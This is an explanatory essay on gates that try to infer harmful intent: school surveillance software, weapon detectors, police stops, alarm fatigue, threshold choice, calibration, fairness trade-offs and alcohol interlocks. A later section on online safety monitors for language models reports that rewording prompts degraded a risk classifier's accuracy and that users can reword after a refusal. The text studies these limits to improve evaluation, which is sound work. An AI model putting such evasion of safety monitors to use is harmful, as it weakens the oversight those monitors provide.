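Some people change their behaviour without triggering an alert. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. In Lawrence, students began asking each other, "Will this get Gaggled?" In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised a student confidentiality for an assignment on mental health, and the monitoring software Gaggle alerted school officials to what the student had disclosed. The school board dropped the software in 2023, after hearing about this case and a report that an alert had revealed a student's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family.

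This kind of cost doesn't fit neatly into C_FP, because it falls on everyone who knows about the monitoring. It can also reduce the benefit. The students who most need help may stop writing about their problems where the school can see them, and another Vancouver counsellor, who asked to remain anonymous, said that students "find a workaround" once they know the software is flagging them. (One student in the Seattle area, who may have been a victim of trafficking, did the opposite and used the monitored account to ask staff for help.)

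Staff time is easier to price. The Vancouver school district agreed to pay $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of one extra counsellor. That price excludes the hours its staff spend on alerts. Within a year, Gaggle issued at least one alert about each of some 2,200 students, a tenth of the district. In hospitals, intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms, according to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*.

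Police stops are a harsher response than an alert, and researchers have measured their effects more thoroughly. *Police stops to reduce crime* (Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues, 2023) combined 40 studies of police stopping pedestrians. Crime was 13% lower in areas with these stops than in comparison areas. But people the police stopped had 46% higher odds of a mental health problem and 36% higher odds of a physical one than people they did not stop. If 20% of similar people who were not stopped had a mental health problem, about 27% of those stopped would have one.

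Only one of the 40 studies was a randomised experiment, and many couldn't establish whether the health problem came before or after the stop. Some of the difference may reflect whom the police choose to stop. If the stops cause even part of it, the total harm could be large, because the police find nothing in most stops. New York's police recorded 685,000 stops in 2011. Petersen and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 7% of the city's stops led to an arrest. At that rate, about 637,000 of the 2011 stops would have led to no arrest.

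People who had been stopped also reported committing more offences, which may cancel part of the benefit. Petersen and colleagues find it hard to recommend stops over tactics such as concentrating police work on small high-crime areas, which tend to reduce crime more and often lack these side effects. The threshold formula can't be used to choose between such tactics, because it compares a response only with doing nothing.

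### How false alarms weaken the next stage

Many gates send their alarms to a person, and designers often set the threshold low because they assume this person will dismiss the false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as the usual approach in safety work, and notes that operators who see many false alarms may respond more slowly or less often. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and hospital staff call it alarm fatigue.

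A single false alarm can slow people's response to later warnings. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers received warnings that an emergency vehicle was approaching. At the third event, drivers who had received only true warnings moved over faster than those who had received a false one. Having had two false alarms rather than one made no difference.

Other experiments are less consistent. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates.

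The evidence from medicine covers much longer periods. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1.3 million reminders that a computer system gave to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance was also lower when reminders about the same patient were repeated. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time, so the problem seems to be the number of reminders and how often they repeat rather than familiarity. The study was observational, and clinicians who receive many reminders may differ in other ways.

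Because of alarm fatigue, a more sensitive detector and its human reviewer can together catch fewer attackers. Suppose that software flags 70% of attackers and sends a reviewer ten alarms a day, and the reviewer recognises 90% of the attackers flagged, so together they catch 63%. Lowering the threshold raises the software's sensitivity to 90% but produces 100 alarms a day. The tired reviewer now recognises only 60% of the attackers flagged, so together they catch 54%. The harm attributed to a false alarm should therefore include the real threats that a reviewer later misses because of it.

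People can also trust a machine too much and accept its output instead of checking it, a tendency called automation bias. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* notes that people rely more on automation when they trust it highly. One of the driving studies cited in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found an advantage in false alarms. Drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard than drivers who relied on a system with no false alarms.

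A reviewer who approves every alarm or dismisses every alarm adds no evidence. The reviewer gives the same answer for attackers and harmless people, so that answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### When a second check is worth making

A second check is useful only if its result could change what the gate does. Doctors use two further thresholds to calculate whether a test could change their decision to treat. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains them for tuberculosis. If the probability of disease before the test is below the lower threshold, even a positive result leaves the disease too unlikely to treat. If it is above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat the patient even if the test is negative.

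The same method works for the gun that should lock only when the probability of an attack is above 0.7%. Suppose a human reviewer confirms 90% of real attackers and wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless people whom the camera flagged. Confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 0.9%, which is enough to lock the gun. With these error rates, a review is worthwhile if the probability of an attack before the review is between about 0.08% and 5.8%. The range is narrower if the review takes time or does harm, which *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* includes in its calculation.

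Now suppose the reviewer sees the same blurred image as the software and wrongly confirms half of the harmless people the software flagged. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.8, and confirmation raises the probability only to 0.18%. The gun should then stay unlocked whatever the reviewer decides, so the review has no value for this decision. Even a reviewer who is very accurate on a random sample of images might be this unhelpful, because the images of harmless people that reach review are the ones that misled the software.

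The Lawrence alerts show how limited such a review can be. Gaggle's employees could read flagged material before the school received it, yet almost two-thirds of the alerts still turned out to be non-issues. The employees see a screenshot of the words that triggered the software, and those words don't reveal that a student was complaining about running in Crocs. A teacher who asks the student gets new evidence, and asking does little harm as long as the school does it before anyone calls the police.

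### Who pays and who decides

Students bear most of the harm from Gaggle's false alarms, but they had little say in how many to accept. Administrators in Lawrence worked with the company to decide what the software would flag. The school board had approved the purchase on its consent agenda, a list of items that members usually pass in a single vote without discussion. One member, a software developer who strongly supported Gaggle, later said the purchase should never have been on that list. The district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a board vote, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026).

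The district also lacked much of the information it needed to choose a threshold well. Budington, in *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, asked the district for any audits of the software's effectiveness or bias. In 2024 the district replied that it had none, only a summary of alert counts by category. Gaggle declined to answer fully, citing its intellectual property, and pointed to a survey of educators. According to the company, respondents said such platforms had helped prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years. In a district the size of Vancouver, that would be about 110 suicides prevented. The figure is hard to believe, and the respondents had no way of knowing which students would otherwise have died.

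Like the AI companies that report users, schools have a reason to set the threshold too low. Gaggle's chief executive told Bryan and Lurye that if a student makes a threat, "the school's going to be held liable", whereas the school's main loss from a false alarm is some staff time. If a district counts only a tenth of the harm from a false alarm but all the harm from a missed threat, its threshold for a rare threat will be about ten times too low.

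Lawsuits can shift some of the cost back to school districts. Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their rights to privacy and press freedom. Student journalists among them had waited months for records they requested about the change of software. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a federal judge found the district had broken the state's open records law and ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. A jury trial on the monitoring itself is due in January 2027. The Kenwood students make a related complaint in their lawsuit, alleging that officials used a gun detector with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", according to Griffith (2026) in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook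 chips*.

### Harms that a formula should not trade

A member of the Lawrence school board defended Gaggle by saying, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good." Many people would object that benefits to others can't justify some harms to innocent people. On this view, jailing a harmless girl wrongs her even if the same policy protects other students. The formula doesn't account for this objection. If C_FN is large enough, the formula will justify almost any response at almost any probability, and C_FN is very large for a school massacre.

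The intuition seems to be common even among doctors, who make such trade-offs regularly. According to de Rooij and colleagues, treating a patient for one common form of tuberculosis has the better expected outcome when the probability of disease is above 2–3%, but most doctors say they would wait until it reached 20–50%. They may consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than a death from untreated disease, but they may also overestimate the dangers of treatment or be thinking of scarce resources.

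The usual reply is that every threshold implies a trade-off, even if no one writes it down. A school that calls the police whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1% is treating a missed attack as 99 times worse than a mistaken call, assuming that the call would prevent the attack. The legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer can also be read as a ratio of costs, which puts the threshold for conviction at about 91%. Someone who thinks that causing harm is worse than allowing it can give false alarms more weight, as Djulbegovic and colleagues' version of the formula permits. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, giving false alarms ten times the weight raises the threshold from about 0.1% to about 1%.

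The reply is right that a school can't avoid choosing, and a written ratio at least lets students and parents argue about it. But extra weight doesn't fully answer the objection, because a large enough C_FN will outweigh it. A gate also differs from a clinic in an important way, because a patient who takes an unnecessary drug accepted the risk for their own health, whereas the girl in Tennessee had no choice and bore the burden of protecting other people.

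Designers can address the objection by limiting the formula to certain responses. A school could use it to decide when a counsellor should talk to a student, but require specific evidence from outside the software before calling the police, however severe the feared attack. Under this rule, the school would sometimes fail to stop an attacker whom a lower threshold would have stopped, and anyone who holds the objection has to accept that.

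## What calibrated inference of intent would require

The threshold formula takes a probability of harm, but most gates produce a score. A score of 0.9 is a probability of 90% only if about 90% of the people who receive it mean harm. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. Without it, a school that has decided to act when the probability of harm exceeds 1% can't tell which scores are above that threshold.

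### Measuring calibration

Evaluators usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort cases into groups by score, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot the share of each group's cases that turned out to be harmful against the group's average score. If the system is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. If only 60% of the cases scored around 90% turn out to be harmful, that point lies well below the diagonal and the system is overconfident.

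When a threat is rare, nearly every case falls into the lowest-scoring group, and the high-scoring groups may contain only a few cases. Suppose ten people received a score near 90% and seven of them were attackers. The true share of attackers among people with such scores could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so the evaluator can't tell whether the system is calibrated or badly overconfident. A single alert, such as the one at Kenwood with its alleged 90% score, is even less informative.

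The Brier score summarises the errors in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0. The table compares four hypothetical systems that judge the same 10,000 people, 100 of whom intend harm. Two of the systems flag the same 500 people, including 50 of the 100 who intend harm.

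| Probabilities the system gives | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to everyone | yes | 0.0099 |
| 0% to everyone | no | 0.0100 |
| 10% to the 500, about 0.5% to the rest | yes | 0.0095 |
| 90% to the 500, about 0.5% to the rest | no | 0.0415 |

The first system is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish between people. The last two rank people in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, but the fourth exaggerates the danger. Its developer could fix it by replacing 90% with 10%. The first system needs better signals, because no such adjustment would help it.

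A Brier score close to 0 means little for a rare threat. In the table, the useful third system scores only 0.0004 better than the useless first one. An evaluator should therefore compare a gate's Brier score with the score it would get by assigning everyone the base rate as their probability.

### Correcting for the base rate

Developers often train a detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. If such a detector is calibrated on its training data, a score of 90% means odds of harm of 9 to 1. The prior odds in the training data were 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. In a place where one case in 1,000 is harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and the same score gives posterior odds of 9 to 999. The probability of harm is then about 0.9%.

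Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a general correction that works for any number of classes. Write P(y|x) for the detector's probability of class y given the signals x, π(y) for the share of that class in the training data, and π′(y) for its share where the detector is in use. The corrected probability is

P′(y|x) = [P(y|x) × π′(y)/π(y)] / Σ [P(k|x) × π′(k)/π(k)]

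where the sum runs over all classes k. In the example, the harmful class gets 0.9 × 0.001/0.5 = 0.0018 and the harmless class gets 0.1 × 0.999/0.5 = 0.1998. Dividing 0.0018 by the sum, 0.2016, again gives 0.9%.

The correction assumes that only the mix of classes has changed, which *Shift Happens* (2021) calls prior probability shift. Harmful and harmless people must each produce the same signals as their counterparts in the training data, and often they don't. Suppose that 45% of the harmful training cases and 5% of the harmless ones score around 90%, which gives the ratio of 9. If 15% of the harmless students at a particular school score that high because they hold phones and snacks near their hips, the ratio is 3 and the correct probability is 0.3%, but the formula would still give 0.9%.

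The correction also requires the new base rate, which nobody may know. Saerens and colleagues proposed estimating it from the detector's own output, by a method that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) sets out:

1. Start with the base rate in the training data.
2. Correct every new case's probability using the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate.
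4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the method is sure to reach the true base rate only if the detector is completely calibrated, and the detector must also be reasonably accurate. These conditions are very demanding when threats are rare. For example, a gate with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, in a place where 0.1% of cases are harmful, flags 10.07% of all cases, almost all of them harmless. If the false positive rate there is really 10.1% but the method still assumes 10%, the gate flags 10.17% of cases and the method estimates a base rate of 0.24%, more than twice the true one. If the rate is really 9.9%, the method estimates that there are no harmful cases.

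A developer can ask a language model for the probability that a user means harm without training it on any such cases, so there is no known class mix to correct for. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) explains that the correction must instead start from the model's implicit prior, the base rate its answers are consistent with. The developer must also estimate this prior, which requires labelled cases.

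### When the gate hides the answer

All these methods compare a score with the person's actual intent, which evaluators rarely observe. They have to use some record in its place, and each kind of record has its own errors.

| Record used as the truth | Harmful people it misses | Harmless people it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | those the police never catch | those the police arrest by mistake |
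| Account ban | users with a good cover story | novelists whose drafts looked like plans |
| Reviewer's reading of a text | users who leave out their purpose | users whose wording sounds alarming |
| Completed attack | those whom somebody stopped, and those who gave up | those who formed the intent only after the gate judged them |

A gate that learns from past bans predicts whether an account will be banned. It can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that 10% of the accounts it scores at 10% end up banned, even if half the bans were mistakes.

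Arrests have the same problem. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people with no new arrest may therefore have committed a new crime. Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but the police catch 60% of the offenders in one and 30% in the other. The arrest records would show reoffending rates of 18% and 9%, and a system calibrated to them would rate the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous.

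More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that developers should give an algorithm all available data. In the example, adding people's addresses would make the algorithm better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

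The gate's decisions also prevent some outcomes from being observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in bail decisions. Researchers can observe whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge released them. The released defendants are not a random sample, because judges try to release the safest ones and may consider things that the records omit, such as the defendant's behavior in court.

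*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that this makes past records informative in only one direction. D'Amour once advised a company that made small loans. When the AI would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment data showed who was right. When the AI would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment data because the loan was never made. Similarly, records can show that a gate let an attacker through, but seldom that someone it stopped was harmless. An evaluator who relied on them would tend to find reasons to make the gate stricter.

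### Recovering some of the missing outcomes

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a remedy called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants (the numbers here are invented).

1. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return to court.
2. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, and the evaluator removes the riskiest 20.
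3. The evaluator counts how many of the remaining 70 failed to return. If it is 8, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

The evaluator knows the outcome for every defendant in this comparison, so they don't have to guess what a detained person would have done. But the method works only if the judges receive similar cases, and it can't test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

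Some kinds of case never have a recorded outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that standard corrections assume every case has some chance of being labelled with its outcome, an assumption that fails when all the experts would make the same decision. For example, every officer would stop a man aiming a rifle at a crowd, so no record will show what such men do if left alone.

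*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) also uses differences between judges, in this case bail judges in New York City, who are assigned almost at random. Correcting for the missing outcomes removed the form of discrimination it measured and made the algorithms' predictions more accurate.

A randomised trial requires fewer assumptions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested a risk assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment used a defendant's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature, without a deposit. A random draw decided whether the judge saw the recommendation, and the judge always made the final decision.

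The design can measure the difference between two sets of decisions, but not the error rate of either. Suppose each arm of such a trial has 1,000 defendants, N of whom would commit a crime if released on a signature. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both arms.

| | Without the recommendation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge imposes cash bail | 250 | 270 |
| Released on a signature and commit a crime (missed) | 150 | 140 |
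| Cash bail, would have committed a crime | N − 150 | N − 140 |
| Cash bail, would not have committed a crime (false alarms) | 400 − N | 410 − N |

With these invented numbers, the recommendation leads to ten fewer misses and ten more false alarms, whatever N is. An evaluator can then decide whether that trade is worthwhile.

In the real trial, where about 1,900 cases were analysed, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. Judges disagreed with the recommendations in about 25% of cases when they saw them and about 30% when they did not. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the recommendations. They could calculate only a range, because in cases where the judge imposed cash bail and the algorithm would not have, nobody knows what the defendant would have done without it. The range was still narrow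 enough to show that the algorithm alone would have made more mistakes than the judges about who would miss court or commit a violent crime. In particular, it tended to produce more false alarms.

A school or an AI company could run the same kind of trial by randomly deciding which reviewers see a gate's score. This would work for common outcomes such as bullying. But if only one person in 100,000 intends an attack, a trial the size of Dane County's would probably include no one who does. A company could also randomly vary a mild response, such as a warning to the user, in cases close to the threshold, but randomly letting suspected gunmen through would be too dangerous.

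### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that an evaluator does have reliable answers and tests a gate on n harmless cases without a single false alarm. If the true false positive rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The evaluator can reject any q for which the chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, the highest rate that remains plausible is

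q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the earlier figure of about 300,000 harmless cases for a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. If there is one false alarm, the test needs about 474,000.

A good gate can easily fail this test. If its true false-alarm rate is 1 in 200,000, half the allowed rate, it still has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 300,000 trials. The evaluator should therefore plan for a larger test.

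The trials must also be independent. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 300,000 frames in 3 hours and 20 minutes, but they might show the same few people in the same corridor. If the software handles those people correctly, most of the frames add no new evidence.

The rule also shows how little some past tests could have proved. The NSA tested SKYNET against 100,000 random phones. Even if the program had flagged none of them, its false positive rate could have been as high as 0.003%, enough to wrongly flag 1,650 of Pakistan's 55 million phone users.

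Sensitivity is harder to test because the test requires harmful cases. The same rule applies to misses, so to show a sensitivity of at least 95%, an evaluator needs about 60 attackers, and the gate must catch them all. If one person in 100,000 is an attacker, a random sample would need about 6 million people to contain 60. The evaluator would also have to learn the true intent of everyone in the sample, since any attackers the gate missed would be among the people it did not flag. The NSA had only seven known cases, and catching all seven would show only that the sensitivity was probably above 65%.

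Checking a random sample of unflagged people is not much help when the threat is rare. Suppose the gate misses five of the ten malicious uses in the earlier example of a million uses. An auditor who investigated 1,000 unflagged uses at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding any of them.

Researchers therefore stage attacks or write malicious prompts themselves. This gives them as many harmful cases as they want but, as in the tests of AI assistants, invented attackers may be easier to catch than real ones.

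### Calibration and equal error rates

A gate can be calibrated for the whole population and still overestimate the danger from one group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration within groups, which rules this out. For example, about 10% of the men who receive a score of 10% must be harmful, and so must about 10% of the women who receive that score.

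Many people would also want harmless members of each group to face the same risk of a false alarm. The two demands conflict when the groups have different base rates. A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, illustrated this conflict. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

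Chouldechova shows that both can be true. She examined 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. For any test, the base rate p, the positive predictive value (PPV), the sensitivity s and the false positive rate (FPR) satisfy

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × s

If PPV and s are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ. The table applies her two base rates to 1,000 people in each group, with an invented value of 60% for both PPV and sensitivity.

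| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 306 | 234 |
| Flagged, and don't reoffend | 204 | 156 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 42% | 26% |

A developer could instead set the false positive rate at 30% in both groups and keep the sensitivity at 60%. A flag would then be correct 68% of the time in the first group but only 56% in the second.

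Kleinberg and colleagues prove a more general result for scores. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p. Let y be the average score of the harmful people and x the average score of the harmless people. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). Suppose x and y are the same in both groups. With base rates of 51% and 39%, x must equal both 1.04 × (1 − y) and 0.64 × (1 − y). This is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. The only other way to avoid the conflict is for the base rates to be equal. The conflict therefore arises however the scores are calculated, including when human judges assign them.

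Choosing what to give up is a moral question. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to doubt this measure is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. If the police brought in another 490 obviously harmless people from the first group and the software cleared them all, the group's false positive rate would fall from 42% to 21%, but the same 204 people would still be wrongly flagged.

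But equal PPVs do little to help a harmless person in the group with more false alarms. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. Removing the gap while keeping the PPVs equal would have required COMPAS to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She suggests that letting the PPVs differ may be better, at least in some cases, for example by using a separate threshold for each group.

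Her argument is strongest when a flag leads to a penalty, because each false alarm then harms an innocent person. Unequal false positive rates matter less when a flag leads to an offer of help. In either case, the base rates come from recorded offences, which patrols can distort, so part of the difference in base rates that creates the conflict may not be real.

### Monitors with a limited false alarm rate

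If a gate's scores are not reliable probabilities, its developer can still choose a threshold that limits how often it raises false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, July 2026) presents such a method. As a language model writes its output, a second model repeatedly scores how safe the text looks, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ.

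To choose λ, the developer collects n safe examples and calculates R(λ), the share that would trigger an alarm at each possible threshold. The developer then picks the highest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below ε on average over the possible sets of examples. A stricter version keeps it below ε with a chosen level of confidence, but usually requires more examples.

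The extra term, 1/(n + 1), makes up for the limited number of examples. It also means that n must be at least 1/ε − 1, even with no false alarms. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 safe examples, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999. To be 95% confident of meeting the 1 in 100,000 limit, the developer needs about 300,000 safe examples with no false alarms, by the rule of three.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on mathematical solutions and on conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, and it kept false alarms within the limit in both. How many unsafe outputs it caught depended on the second model. It caught nearly all with a model trained for the task, but fewer than 80% with a general safety model on another dataset. The method limits one kind of error, but it can't make a weak signal informative. It also doesn't limit the share of alarms that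 are false, which still depends on how common unsafe outputs are.

A developer can use the same method to limit misses instead, but must then calibrate it on unsafe examples. With seven such examples, as in the SKYNET test, the lowest miss rate the method could guarantee is one in eight.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor is later used on. A school can break this condition unintentionally by calibrating a gun detector in September and staging a musical with prop rifles in March. Attackers have a reason to break it deliberately. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a classifier trained to sort plainly worded prompts into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. It classified 78.5% of the plain prompts correctly, but only 59.1% of prompts rewritten to evade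 it.

### Declining to judge

In Skalse and colleagues' own method, the monitor abstains on a small, random share of prompts, and a person supplies the correct labels. These labels show how well every possible threshold would have done on those prompts, which are representative of the rest because they are chosen at random. The monitor can therefore adjust its threshold without feedback on its own decisions.

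On the other prompts, it gives a set of possible categories and widens the set when more caution is needed. It would ask about 10,000 questions over a million prompts. With 32 possible thresholds, the share of prompts whose set includes the correct category would, on average, be at most 4.7 percentage points below the chosen target. In a test on the rewritten prompts with a target of 75%, the sets included the correct category about 72% of the time and contained about three of the 14 categories on average. When a set contains "safe" and two kinds of risk, someone else still has to decide what to do.

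The guarantee holds even if someone who knows the classifier and the method chose all the prompts in advance. It doesn't cover a user who rewords the next prompt based on what the monitor did, which is easy to do after a refusal.

The guarantee covers only the average over all prompts, so a monitor could meet it while misclassifying every harmful prompt, since these are rare. The method also relies on the reviewer knowing the correct label. A reviewer can tell whether a text describes a weapon, but may be no better than the software at judging why the user wrote it.

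Abstaining can also make a gate look better than it is. A gate that decides only the easiest tenth of its cases may be right almost every time, but it leaves all the difficult ones to a person. Its accuracy therefore means little unless readers also know what share of cases it left undecided.

Developers can monitor a calibrated system for failure, but they will detect it late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with a language model's judgements to detect when a deployed model's error rate has risen too far. In one test, the error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the comparison method.

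### What an evaluation should publish

Medical researchers have already agreed on rules for part of this problem. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that a dataset's documentation explain who chose the labels and how they produced them, and identify labels that rely on personal discretion or on a substitute for the real quantity. An evaluation of a gate that judges intent should publish at least the following:

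1. The definition of a harmful case, the record that stands in for intent, and how often two people labelling the same case agree.
2. The number of harmful and harmless cases, the number of different people they come from, and whether the harmful ones are real or staged.
3. The kinds of harmless case, including those that most resemble attacks, with separate results for each kind.
4. The threshold, the response it triggers, and the numbers of true and false positives and negatives at that threshold.
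5. The 95% limits for the sensitivity and the false positive rate, even if the test produced no errors.
6. The base rate in the test, the estimated base rate in use and its source, and the positive predictive value across the plausible range.
7. A reliability diagram with the number of cases in each group, and the Brier score beside the score for giving everyone the base rate.
8. The number of people the gate flagged in real use, how many turned out to be harmful or harmless, and how many cases nobody ever resolved.
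9. The method for finding attackers whom the gate missed, and how many it found.
10. Calibration, false positive rates and sensitivity for each group of people, and the reason for equalising one of them rather than another.
11. The share of cases the gate passed to a person, what evidence that person had, and how often they overruled it.
12. Results against people who knew how the gate worked and tried to evade it, the date of the last calibration, and the change in error rates that would make the operator switch the gate off.

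## Gates that depend less on knowing intent

Gates that depend on a person's intent are hard to evaluate because nobody can look up what the person intended. Some designers check something else instead, such as the alcohol in a driver's breath or the date of birth on a passport. DJI's no-fly zones used the drone's location. Such checks are easier to verify, but they may cover only part of the harm the designer wants to prevent.

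| Design | What it checks | Errors that remain | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol interlock | Alcohol in a breath sample | Misses other drugs and tiredness | A driver who uses another car |
| Impairment detection in new cars | Alcohol, or signs of poor driving | Stops sober drivers, misses drunk ones | A driver with an older car |
| Gun that refuses certain targets | What the gun is pointing at | Locks in self-defence, or fires at a victim it misclassifies | An attacker with an older gun |
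| Verified access to an AI model | Identity and profession | Admits a professional with a harmful purpose | An insider, or someone using an insider's account |
| Age prediction | Patterns of use, then a selfie or ID | Treats some minors as adults and some adults as minors | A teenager on an adult's account |
| Graduated response | The user's answers and any later evidence | Believes some lies and doubts some honest people | A practised liar |

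### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol interlock is a breath tester that keeps a car from starting if the driver's reading is above a set limit. In most US states that limit is a blood alcohol concentration of 0.02 grams per decilitre, a quarter of the usual legal limit of 0.08. States mostly require interlocks for people convicted of drunk driving.

The driver's intentions hardly matter here, because someone who is drunk is dangerous even if they mean to drive carefully. But a breath sample doesn't show who gave it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explains that a second test after the car has started is partly meant to stop a sober friend from starting it for the driver.

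According to MADD's *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026), interlocks blocked 2,656,155 attempts to start a car in 2025. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), a campaign group, got the figures from the companies that sell the devices. Only 336,883 of the blocked attempts, or 13%, involved a reading of 0.08 or more, the usual legal limit. The other 87% were false alarms if the gate is meant to stop only people over that limit, but not if it is meant to stop convicted drivers from drinking at all before they drive, provided the device measured correctly. The low limit is still easy to defend, because a driver who is blocked unnecessarily usually loses some time or a taxi fare, while a drunk driver may kill someone.

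Reoffending is a better measure of how much drunk driving interlocks prevent than blocked attempts are, since one driver can try several times in an evening. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* cites two meta-analyses in which interlocks reduced reoffending by about 64% while they were on the car. In all but one of the evaluations it reviews, the benefit ended once the device was removed. Drivers whom the interlock had often blocked were more likely to reoffend afterwards, so its log also helps predict reoffending. Some states use the log this way and extend the order for drivers with too many blocked attempts.

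Offenders can most easily get around an interlock by not having one installed. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving* notes that they can claim to have no car, or promise not to drive, and then use an unregistered car or somebody else's. MADD says that in 37 states at least some offenders can get a licence back without ever having used an interlock. Even so, *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which states that required interlocks for everyone convicted had 26% fewer drivers above 0.08 in fatal crashes than states with no such law. States with strict laws may also take other measures against drunk driving, so interlocks may not explain the whole difference.

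### Detecting impairment in every car

In 2021 Congress decided to extend the idea to drivers with no conviction. It ordered a rule requiring new passenger cars to detect impairment without the driver having to do anything, and to prevent or limit driving if they do detect it. The car may measure alcohol, monitor the person's driving, or both.

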